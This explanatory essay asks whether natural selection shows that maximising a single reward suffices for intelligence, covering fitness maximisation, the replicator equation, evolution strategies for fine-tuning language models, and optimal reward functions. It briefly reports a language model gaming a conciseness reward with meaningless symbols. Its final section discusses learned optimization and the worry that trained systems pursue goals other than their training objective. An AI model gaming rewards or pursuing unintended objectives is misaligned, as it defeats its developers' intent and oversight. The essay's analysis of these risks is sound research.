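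### Chance and the level at which selection acts

Drift is stronger in smaller populations. The geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula gives the probability that a new mutation eventually takes over. In an asexual population of 100, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% takes over about 0.9% of the time, almost as often as one with no effect (1%). In a population of 10,000, the same mutation has a chance of about four in a trillion. Small populations can therefore accumulate slightly harmful changes that selection would remove from large ones.

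Drift of this kind is a fairly mild problem for the premise, since a noisy search can still have an objective. A less familiar effect of chance, noise-induced selection, is harder to dismiss. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (2024) derives a version of Fisher's theorem for finite populations, with an extra term for this effect. Noise-induced selection can push mean fitness in a consistent direction even if all types have the same fitness, provided that they differ in how randomly their births and deaths occur.

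The premise also leaves open whose reproductive success matters. A gene can spread while reducing the reproductive success of the organisms that carry it. A gene normally gets into half of a male's sperm. Suppose a rare gene gets into 90% of them but reduces his number of offspring by a fifth. If he would otherwise have had 100 offspring, he has 80, and 72 of them inherit the gene. An ordinary gene would have reached 50 of the 100, so the rare gene spreads through males even though it makes them less fertile. Some mice carry genes of this type.

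Selection between groups can work against selection within them. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Each animal's fitness is 1 plus twice the share of altruists in its group, minus 0.2 if the animal is an altruist. The share of altruists falls within each group, from 80% to 78.7% in one and from 20% to 17.6% in the other. But the group with more altruists grows much faster, so their share across both groups rises from 50% to 56.8%. If the groups never mixed again, selfish animals would eventually replace the altruists.

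Applying the Price equation to individual animals or to whole groups gives the same total change if the calculations are correct. When groups are the units, the covariance term describes selection between groups, and the transmission term includes selection within them. But the two descriptions differ in what is being selected, so any answer to what selection maximises differs too.

### Whether organisms behave as if they maximised fitness

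Defenders of fitness maximisation mostly no longer rely on the population's average fitness. The biologist Alan Grafen has argued for decades that selection leads individual organisms to behave as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, a measure W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts an individual's own offspring, minus those it owes to help from others, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, with each relative's extra offspring weighted by how closely that relative is related to the individual. Giving up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more therefore increases inclusive fitness, since full siblings have a relatedness of ½ and 3 × ½ is greater than 1.

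In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory* (2009), Grafen argues that the view that selection maximises nothing comes from misunderstanding what fitness maximisation means. His "formal Darwinism" project treats each organism as if it were solving the problem of choosing, from all feasible forms and behaviours, the one with the highest expected fitness. He proves links between how well organisms solve this problem and how gene frequencies change. If every organism has the best feasible option, selection has no differences to act on and no feasible alternative would spread. If some organisms do better than others, each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with success.

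Birch accepts the proofs but not the conclusion that organisms will tend to maximise fitness. Grafen's conditions can hold at a moment when the population is about to change. If everyone carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, everyone has the best feasible form, yet half of the next generation will carry two copies or none. Grafen himself has drawn attention to awkward genetic cases. The links also don't imply that a series of successful genes adds up to an improvement, because they hold just as well when strategies replace each other in an endless cycle. The proofs also assume no mutation, and the extension to social behaviour still excludes cases in which fitness depends on how common a type is.

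Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, reach a similar conclusion. Ecologists who assume maximisation also assume that selection has plenty of variation to work on and that genetics rarely interferes. Grafen's links would hold even if both assumptions were false, so the links can't justify them. If anything justifies the assumptions, it is the success of ecologists' predictions.

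Despite this criticism, each animal at the end point of the hawk–dove game is doing the best it can given what the others do. Hawks and doves both earn 0.5, so no animal could do better by switching strategy, although all of them would be better off in a population of doves. Birch sees this as the main advantage of applying the maximisation claim to individuals, and doubts only that evolution reliably reaches such a state. He suggests looking for limited conditions under which selection does maximise fitness, then checking whether they held while a particular trait evolved.

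Even supporters of the idea that selection maximises a single quantity disagree about which quantity it is. The biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the offspring an animal owes to help from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the new measure counts some offspring twice. They argue that an organism can appear to maximise a quantity only if the organism controls it and selection favours genes that increase it. They think inclusive fitness meets both conditions, and call the idea that organisms appear designed to maximise fitness an "incredibly useful approximation". This is a much weaker claim than saying that selection has an objective in the way a chess program does.

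### How much of the premise survives

A defender of the argument could reply that artificial learners have moving objectives too. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so the reward it could expect from a given strategy changed as its opponent improved. Its average result against itself also stayed level, however strong it became, because every win for one side was a loss for the other. Still, few people would deny that AlphaZero was trained to maximise reward. The same applies to multi-agent reinforcement learning in general, where several agents learn at once and each is part of the others' environment.

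This is a good reply to the objection that a moving objective disqualifies evolution as a precedent, but it also narrows what evolution is a precedent for. An agent that collects pebbles alone has a fixed target, in that learning does not change how many pebbles a given policy would bring. Frank compares selection with gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the error while treating the others as constant. On a fixed, smooth measure of error, a small enough step in that direction reduces the error. In the hawk–dove game, by contrast, any step towards more hawks, however small, lowers the average payoff. Evolution therefore resembles a population of competing learners more than a lone agent improving its score.

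Silver and colleagues can accept most of this, since they describe evolution as maximising fitness only "at an abstract level". Competition might support their case, because an improving opponent keeps making the task harder. But competition doesn't guarantee progress, since learners can cycle through the same strategies without improving.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (Birch, 2019) distinguishes using fitness to predict which genes will spread from using it as a standard by which later organisms are better than earlier ones. As a predictor, fitness works very generally, although chance and biased inheritance can interfere, and in this sense selection has a single criterion. As a standard of improvement, it works only under special conditions, and nobody has shown that those conditions held throughout the evolution of human intelligence. The argument from evolution can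 therefore still claim that one criterion, relative reproductive success, governed the process, but not that evolution increased the same quantity for billions of years.

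## Whether fitness works as a reward signal

The argument from evolution also assumes that fitness is like a reward in the respects that matter. Natural selection could have a single criterion, relative reproductive success, even if that criterion worked nothing like the food pellets an animal gets for pulling a lever.

### How fitness differs from a reward

No organism receives its fitness. A lever-puller gets a pellet and changes what it does next because of it. A squirrel gets nuts, warmth and the occasional fright, but nothing it senses tells it how many surviving offspring it can expect. (Pleasure at eating does act on the squirrel as a reward, but selection shaped that pleasure, and it is not the same thing as fitness.)

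The result also comes too late for the squirrel to use, because its surviving offspring can't be fully counted until around the end of its life. AlphaZero had to wait until the end of a game for its result too, but it could use that result to improve its play in later games.

Even a complete count of an animal's offspring doesn't show which actions contributed to it. One squirrel may raise three young while its neighbour raises two because it chose a good hiding place, narrowly escaped a hawk or had a milder winter in its part of the wood, and the count would be the same in each case.

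Selection acts on populations, whereas a reward acts on the agent that gets it. A squirrel's success changes how common its genes are in the next generation, but it doesn't change the squirrel's own genes.

Fitness is also a summary that biologists calculate from births and deaths, whereas a reward is an event during learning, when a number arrives and the learning rule uses it. Nothing in the wood delivers a fitness value to the squirrels, and those with good memories would spread just as fast if nobody had ever defined fitness.

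These objections all hold if the learner is an individual squirrel, but several weaken if the learner is the whole population and each squirrel is one of its trials. The mathematical comparisons treat the population as the learner.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose a population contains several types that reproduce asexually. Let xᵢ be the share of type i and wᵢ its fitness. Each generation multiplies the numbers of type i by wᵢ and the size of the whole population by the mean fitness w̄, so the new share is:

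xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄

This is the discrete replicator equation. It gives the earlier result that variant A, with a fitness of 1.1 against B's 1.0, grows from 50% to 52.4% of the population in one generation.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in, has the same form:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and its new share to the probability afterwards. Its fitness corresponds to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The statistician Cosma Shalizi independently found the same correspondence that year.

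For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 55% of the time. One head raises the probability that it is biased to 52.4%, and ten heads in a row raise it to 72%. These are also variant A's shares after one and ten generations, because 0.55 is 1.1 times 0.50.

Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that a population learns about its environment as a Bayesian statistician would only under selection without mutation in an infinite population. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero can never gain any, just as selection can't spread a type that is absent, and Bayes' rule has no equivalent of mutation. According to *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024), selection and mutation together correspond to filtering, a way of tracking something that moves, such as an aircraft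 on a noisy radar screen. Filtering alternates between a step that allows for movement and a step that takes in new evidence.

The analogy is also safer for describing Bayesian updating as selection than the reverse, because Bayesian updating is a special case of the replicator equation. Harper notes that a type's fitness can depend on the rest of the population, as a hawk's does, while the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how likely the other hypotheses are. Iacovacci adds that the equation describes proportional growth of any kind, including growth that nobody would call learning. For example, if someone splits their money between an account that pays 10% interest and one that pays none, the two shares follow the equation exactly.

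### Selection and policy gradients

The continuous version of the equation gives a closer link to reinforcement learning. If type i grows at a rate fᵢ, then the logarithm of its numbers rises at that rate, and the logarithm of the whole population rises at the average rate f̄. The logarithm of the type's share is the difference between the two, so it changes at a rate of fᵢ − f̄. Multiplying by the share gives:

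ẋᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here ẋᵢ is the rate at which the share changes.

A learner that chooses among fixed options, such as two levers, can use a softmax policy, which gives each option a score yₐ and chooses it with probability πₐ proportional to exp(yₐ). Policy-gradient methods adjust the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest for a given size of step, and that direction depends on how the step is measured. The ordinary gradient measures the step by how far the scores move, while the natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change.

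A short derivation in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that, under the natural gradient, each score rises at a rate equal to that option's reward, rₐ. The logarithm of πₐ is yₐ minus a term that all the options share, so it changes at a rate of rₐ − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. It follows that:

π̇ₐ = πₐ(rₐ − r̄)

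This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of shares and rewards in place of growth rates. (Rewards match growth rates, which are logarithms of fitness per generation, because fitnesses multiply over time while rewards add up.)

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary gradient, unlike the replicator equation, also scales each score's change by the option's current probability, so an option that the learner rarely chooses recovers slowly. Suppose a learner pulls the better lever only 1% of the time, and the levers pay out on 60% and 30% of pulls. With the same step size, the probability of pulling the better lever rises about fifty times as fast under the replicator equation as under the ordinary gradient.

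Hennes and colleagues tested this on a game in which the learner wins by matching an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds, then tails. The ordinary method was slow to switch to tails, and the longer the game, the further it fell behind the best fixed choice. The rule based on the replicator equation fell behind by nearly the same amount regardless of the game's length. So the link is close enough for an idea from evolutionary theory to improve a learning algorithm.

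Natural selection matches reward learning exactly only when there is a single situation, the options never change, and the learner sees the reward that every option would have given. A large population comes close to meeting the last condition because its types all live at the same time, but a single agent has to try one option at a time and estimate the rewards of the others.

The replicator equation leaves out much of what reinforcement learning relies on in harder problems. It treats a squirrel's whole life as one choice, although the squirrel makes thousands of decisions, many in response to something it has just seen or heard. The equation also has no value estimates, which are predictions of future reward. A chess program that has learned to expect defeat after losing its queen can learn from the loss of the queen without waiting for checkmate. Natural selection doesn't use such predictions,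 although the brains it produced do.

The replicator equation's fixed list of variants is an equally serious gap. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁶⁰, and no population can contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The equation describes how selection changes how common existing variants are, but not how a population arrives at good ones.

### What a population can learn from overall scores

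The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of this missing part, which he called evolvability. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) summarises the model, in which an organism is a rule that responds +1 or −1 to every situation it might meet, and an ideal rule always gives the best response. An organism's performance is the average of its response multiplied by the ideal one. It is 1 if the organism is always right and 0 if it is right half the time.

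In each generation, mutation offers a limited number of variants. Selection moves the population to a variant that performs measurably better or, if there is none, to one that performs about as well. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if some mutation scheme reliably gets close to any rule in it, without the population or the number of generations becoming unmanageably large as the situations become more complicated.

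In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those learnable from correlational queries. A learner using these queries proposes a rule and finds out, to within some error, how well it correlates with the ideal rule, but never finds out the right response to any single situation. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of the result. Anything evolvable can be learned from correlational queries, which is easy to show because performance in Valiant's model of evolution is itself a correlation. To prove the converse, Feldman constructed mutation schemes that carry out the learner's queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal rules that drift over time, so drift alone does not put evolution in a different class of learner.

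Some simple rules are beyond any learner of this kind, and the standard example is parity. The learner faces a panel of 100 switches on which every pattern of on and off is equally common. The right response depends on whether an odd or even number of switches in some hidden group are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, or about 10³⁰. A rule that gets the group wrong by a single switch is right exactly half the time, so selection has no partial success to favour.

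Choosing queries more cleverly barely helps. If each answer is accurate only to within 0.001, it may rule out no more than a million groups, so finding the right one could take about 10²⁴ queries. A learner that sees individual patterns with the right responses needs little more than 100 such examples, because it can find the group by solving simultaneous equations.

Survival doesn't depend on parity puzzles, but this one shows how much the form of the feedback matters. An agent rewarded after every response can tell which responses were right, and could solve the puzzle. If the agent instead gets only a noisy total for many thousands of responses, it is still maximising reward, but it is in the same position as an evolving population. Selection also produced people, who can work out the hidden group from examples, so the limit applies only to what selection builds in directly.

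### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are algorithms that improve a neural network by randomly changing its parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) and moving towards the changes that score better. They need only one score for each altered copy, so, like natural selection, they work without a record of how much each action contributed to that score.

Let F(θ) be the total reward that a network with parameters θ earns. Because F may jump abruptly, the method works with a blurred version of it, J(θ), which is the average of F(θ + σε) over random perturbations ε. Each entry of ε is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the change. A perturbed network x = θ + σε then has a probability density proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). The gradient of this density with respect to θ is the density itself times (x − θ)/σ²,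 which equals ε/σ. Averaging F with this weight gives:

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

With n perturbed copies, the estimate is (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where each copy's random change εᵢ is weighted by that copy's score Fᵢ. Suppose there is one parameter, σ is 0.1, and the copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1 score 5.2 and 4.8. The estimate is (5.2 − 4.8)/(2 × 0.1) = 2, so the score rises by about two per unit increase in the parameter.

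The estimate gets noisier as the number of parameters, d, increases. Suppose one direction in parameter space raises the reward and the others don't affect it. Each perturbation has a component of typical size 1 in the useful direction and a useless remainder of length about √d. Averaging over n copies preserves the useful part, while the remainders point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving a length of about √(d/n). Reducing the noise to the size of the signal therefore takes about d copies.

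Only some parameters make an optimization problem harder. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simple model whose inputs and parameters are all duplicated. The model is twice as large, but the problem is no harder. Random changes to the parameters do harm only in directions that affect the score, so the effective number of parameters can be far below the actual number.

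Policy gradients add randomness to every action, so the variance of their estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode. Evolution strategies vary the parameters instead, so the variance of their estimate doesn't depend on the number of steps. A single score at the end of a long life is therefore less of a handicap for evolution strategies than for policy gradients.

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. With 1,440 parallel processes, it trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games it matched the final performance of A3C, a well-known reinforcement-learning algorithm of the time, but used 3 to 10 times as much data. With about the same computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

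### Fine-tuning language models

These networks had at most a few million parameters, and most researchers assumed that the method would not work with billions. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune whole language models with only 30 perturbed copies per step. In their main task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms commonly used for language models, and gave every method the same number of evaluations. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of their seven models solved.

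| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies also came first on the other three, but the size of their lead is disputed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds that the method comes within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but does not beat it, and suggests that different implementations or settings may explain the discrepancy. It also claims that the method makes models lose abilities they had before. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the evidence for this loss comes from one model, one training task and a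 small training set.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues made much larger populations practical by building each perturbation from two narrow matrices. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35%, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. A 14-billion-parameter model trained for 12 hours on 32 GPUs improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. Using narrow matrices adds little noise. By a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the variance factor for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is about a million with full perturbations and only 0.4% higher with the narrowest ones.

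Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough to guide the fine-tuning of a model with seven billion parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for every unit the model moves in the useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones (√(7 billion / 30)). Fine-tuning still works because most of this movement does little harm to the model's performance. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) finds that the number of copies needed depends largely on how the designers define and normalise the reward. If the reward is the number of correct answers, for example, comparing two copies with equal scores doesn't show which way to move the parameters.

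Dailey and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on small Sudoku puzzles kept improving through long stretches in which all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from. The less bad copies still pointed in good directions, and averaging removed enough of the noise for the combined step to help. This looks quite unlike natural selection, because engineers added the averaging. In an asexual population, if every mutant is worse than its parent, selection simply favours the parent's type.

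All these fine-tuning results start from models already pretrained to predict a large body of human text. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that one can fine-tune such models by adjusting far fewer numbers than they have parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may be why small populations are enough.

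*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) gives more direct evidence that much of the success of reward-based training comes from pretraining. Gan and Isola altered pretrained models at random and found that a greater share of the changes improved performance on a given task in larger models. They then scored thousands of random variants and had the best 50 vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies without any step-by-step learning, although part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers. In a smaller experiment on predicting curves, a network with no pretraining had no good variants nearby in weight space, while one pretrained on several kinds of curve had many.

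Evolution strategies can train small networks from scratch, but this can take far more computation than gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues trained a six-layer language model with evolution strategies alone, using populations of up to 1,048,576. Its prediction error reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent. But the largest population needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent, and a population of two did much worse. Their method also equalled or beat the 2017 version on 14 of 16 control tasks and games, using small networks trained from scratch.

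Fine-tuning a pretrained model is like natural selection acting on an animal that already has a capable brain. The experiments show that one overall score per trial can redirect existing abilities, but they are much weaker evidence that such a score can create those abilities.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Rewards in machine learning can also arrive late, as fitness does, so the delay is a difference of degree. AlphaZero learned from one result per game, and evolution strategies learn from one score per episode. Selection acts on populations, which is also a difference of degree. A softmax policy spreads probability over options much as a population spreads its members over types, and evolution strategies use an actual population of networks.

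Fitness is an expected number of offspring, so it corresponds to the expected total reward of a policy. An agent never receives that expected total, only a sample of it, the reward from a particular episode. The offspring of a particular squirrel are likewise a sample of fitness. The objection that fitness is only a summary therefore rests on a mistaken comparison between fitness and sampled reward.

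Credit assignment is harder to classify. Selection assigns credit to heritable differences rather than to individual actions. Iacovacci treats each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case. If mutants keep leaving more offspring, the mutation spreads, whichever actions were responsible. A learner that gets one score per episode assigns credit in a similar way. Learning with a reward for every response differs in kind, because in cases like parity no feasible number of overall scores can replace the rewards for individual responses.

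A reward is also a separate measurement, which someone chooses and can get wrong. When Qiu and colleagues used GRPO to make a model's answers more concise, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well. Natural selection has no separate measurement to get wrong, because leaving more offspring is itself how a type spreads. Evolution therefore offers no precedent for the problem of choosing a good reward.

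The most important difference in kind between fitness and reward is that an organism never receives its fitness. An agent can use rewards while it is still acting to predict what will happen next and change course. A squirrel cannot learn from the number of its descendants, so whatever it learns during its life must depend on some other signal. Selection is therefore a reasonable precedent for an outer loop that scores whole lifetimes. A squirrel learning during its life is a closer precedent for an agent that learns from rewards as they arrive, which is the kind Silver and colleagues mainly describe.

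## The rewards evolution built into animals, and what animals pursue

Animals can't learn from their own fitness, so natural selection gave them several other signals to learn from. Babies like sweet tastes and dislike pain before anyone teaches them to, and they learn to repeat what led to sweetness and avoid what led to pain. The evolutionary precedent therefore has an outer loop of selection for reproductive success and an inner loop of learning from built-in rewards. How much we can learn about the inner loop from the outer one depends on how the built-in rewards relate to fitness.

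### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this two-level picture into a definition. (Satinder Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*.) They start with a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments it could be born into, and a fitness function F that scores whole lifetimes. The agent never sees F. It lives in an environment drawn at random, learns from its reward function r, and leaves a history h, which is the record of everything it observed and did. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner has the highest expected fitness:

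r* = arg max E[F(h) | r]

Here r ranges over all the available reward functions, and the expectation E averages over environments and over chance events within a life.

One of the available functions directly rewards the agent for whatever raises its fitness, for example with a reward of 1 for each birth, so the optimal reward function must do at least as well as this one. It is still unclear whether another function does better, and by how much.

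In their first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. One corner always has food and another has water. These corners differ between environments but stay fixed for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

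The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst reduces reward slightly, by 0.04 per step, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. The size of the penalty mattered because some agents got so much reward for not being thirsty that they kept drinking and ate too little.

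A fitness-based reward works less well here because it gives the agent no immediate sign that drinking was useful. In this form of Q-learning, a reward changes the estimated value of the last action before it, and each further trip along the same path changes the estimate for one action earlier. If the food is ten steps from the water, the agent would need about ten successful trips before its estimate for leaving the water changed at all. Thirst also returns before the end of the walk about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With a small penalty for thirst, the agent can start learning that drinking is useful from its first drink.

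A second limitation involves exploration. Because the agent's estimates all started near zero, a slightly negative reward for hunger soon makes any action the agent has tried without finding food look worse than the actions it hasn't tried, so it tries those next. A reward of zero for hunger doesn't have this effect, which is probably why the simplest fitness-based rewards did very poorly.

The gap can be far larger. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor, which the agent could see only by standing on its square. The agent planned ahead using a model of its world that took into account only what it could sense at the moment. When rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1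 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with about 61 for an agent that moved at random, because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before.

With the best reward function found in the search, the agent ate about 409 worms. That function put a weight of only 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place. The second reward was in effect a crude form of curiosity, and it made up for the defect in the agent's model.

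In another experiment, food appeared in two boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box mildly rewarding from the start. Agents with this function spent the first 10,000 steps running between the boxes, which looked like play, and they already knew the route when the food arrived.

These results arise because real learners have short lives and incomplete information. The best reward for them compensates for what they can't work out in time. An agent that could sense everything relevant and had unlimited time to learn in a stable environment would eventually learn the fittest behaviour from a reward for fitness alone. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached the same conclusion about human desires. A person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting as many descendants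 as possible, but for anyone else, wanting food and sex has evolutionary value.

The experiments do not show that natural selection finds the best rewards, because researchers chose which features a reward could depend on and tried nearly every combination. This search took a lot of computation even in such small worlds. To find a reward that helps an agent learn within a lifetime of 20,000 steps, researchers in the box experiment tested 54,000 reward functions over 200 lifetimes each, which takes 216 billion steps.

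In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of creatures that each inherited two small neural networks. One network rated the creature's current situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's actions and learned to repeat those that led to better-rated situations. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced and the rest died, so nobody had to calculate a fitness score. Populations that could both evolve and learn were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than those that could do only one. Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far beyond the planned end, and it eventually died out.

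Singh and colleagues point out that this simulation evolved secondary rewards, ratings of how promising a situation is. Their own agents inherited only primary rewards, like the pleasure of eating, and had to learn the ratings.

### One number or several

Animals have many built-in rewards, which *Scalar reward is not enough* cites as evidence against the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The paper accepts that evolution optimises one thing, reproductive fitness, though most population geneticists would not go that far. But it argues that organisms have no single primary objective. Mammals seek food, water, sex and company, and each of these divides further. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, gut signals and detectors of its concentration in the blood. The paper also argues that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can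 wait for hours or days.

Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a general solution to maximising reward will also solve special cases, such as problems with several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry, and that weighted sums can miss good compromises between objectives.

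Suppose an animal can get 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 units of each. If food and water each have a weight of 0.5, the first two options score 5 and the compromise scores 4. Any other weights that sum to 1 raise one of the extreme options above 5 and leave the compromise at 4. So no weighted sum ranks the compromise first, even though it is the only option that keeps the animal alive.

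But a single reward can take forms other than a weighted sum. If the animal gets a reward whenever the smaller of its two totals rises, the compromise earns 4 and the extremes earn nothing. Such a reward has to depend on what the animal already has, as the rewards from hunger and thirst do. The best reward in the hungry–thirsty experiment was also a single number that depended on both needs. One number can also drop sharply after a burn and slowly as the stomach empties, so the different timescales of pain and hunger aren't a decisive objection to a single reward.

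Strict priorities are harder to represent with a single number. If an animal would not accept any loss of safety, however tiny, for any amount of food, and both can vary continuously, no single number can express its preferences. But if the animal can distinguish only 100 levels of food, numbered 0 to 99, and safety comes in whole steps, then 100 times the safety level plus the food level does express them. Since no nervous system has unlimited precision, the continuous case may matter little in practice.

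The paper's better argument is that an agent that tracks food, water and safety separately can learn about all of them at once, then change its behaviour almost immediately when one becomes more urgent. If the agent receives only a total, it has little information to guide it when its needs change. Silver and colleagues could reply that their agent also learns from its observations, which may include the taste of salt, and so can learn where the salt is before it needs any. The dispute is then about how efficiently an agent learns, and the claim that one reward could be enough in principle survives. But animals aren't an example of general intelligence arising from a reward as simple as one point per pebble.

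The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suspects that built-in rewards are the main reason for the brain's efficiency. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple loss functions, which measure the error a network learns to reduce. He suggested that evolution may have built many complicated ones for different parts of the brain and different stages of development. Together they would act as a curriculum and encode what had worked for earlier generations.

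This raises the question of how genes can attach a reward to something no ancestor encountered. Marblestone's example is the embarrassment he would feel if a famous AI researcher heard him explain that researcher's theory badly. Evolution couldn't have prepared him for podcasts or that researcher. His answer comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a "steering subsystem" with innate responses and a "learning subsystem" that builds up knowledge of the world.

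A fear of spiders shows how the two could work together. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses, and it triggers a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance, using concepts the person has acquired. One of these is the concept of a spider, so eventually the word "spider" can be enough to cause alarm. The same process could attach innate shame to the opinion of a particular scientist.

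Marblestone calls his view a hunch. He says that nobody knows what the cortex learns to predict or by what algorithm, and that evolution may also have improved the brain's architecture. If he is right, though, evolution produced intelligence largely by shaping the rewards. A single criterion in the outer loop would still have been enough, but only because it first produced an elaborate set of rewards for the inner loop. Engineers who gave a learner one simple reward would skip that step.

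### Why people do not aim at fitness

Selection for reproductive success produced people who use contraception. If men aimed to have as many descendants as possible, they would compete to donate to sperm banks, but few men ever donate. People pursue things that used to correlate with reproduction, such as sex, food, status and the welfare of the children they already have.

Under the optimal reward framework, this should happen even if selection works very well, because the best reward for a limited learner usually isn't fitness. The learner therefore comes to pursue something else, and the difference may have no visible effect until the environment changes. For example, someone could add a food substitute to the hungry–thirsty world that stops hunger but contains no nutrients, and put it right next to the water. An agent rewarded for not being hungry would switch to the substitute because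 the walk is shorter. Its reward would go up, but its fitness would fall to zero if fitness depended on nutrients.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) made this a central concern of AI safety. It distinguished the objective a training process optimises from the objective, if any, that the trained system pursues, and used evolution and humans as an example. It also gave one reason the two might differ. A baby that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out why stubbing its toe was bad for that goal, which a baby can't do. A baby that dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe with almost no computation.

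In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the stronger conclusion that "you don't get what you train for". One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to energy, but people now devise ways to satisfy that taste without the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an artificial system's preferences would likewise match its training only under training conditions, and that a sufficiently capable system would satisfy those preferences in ways nobody intended.

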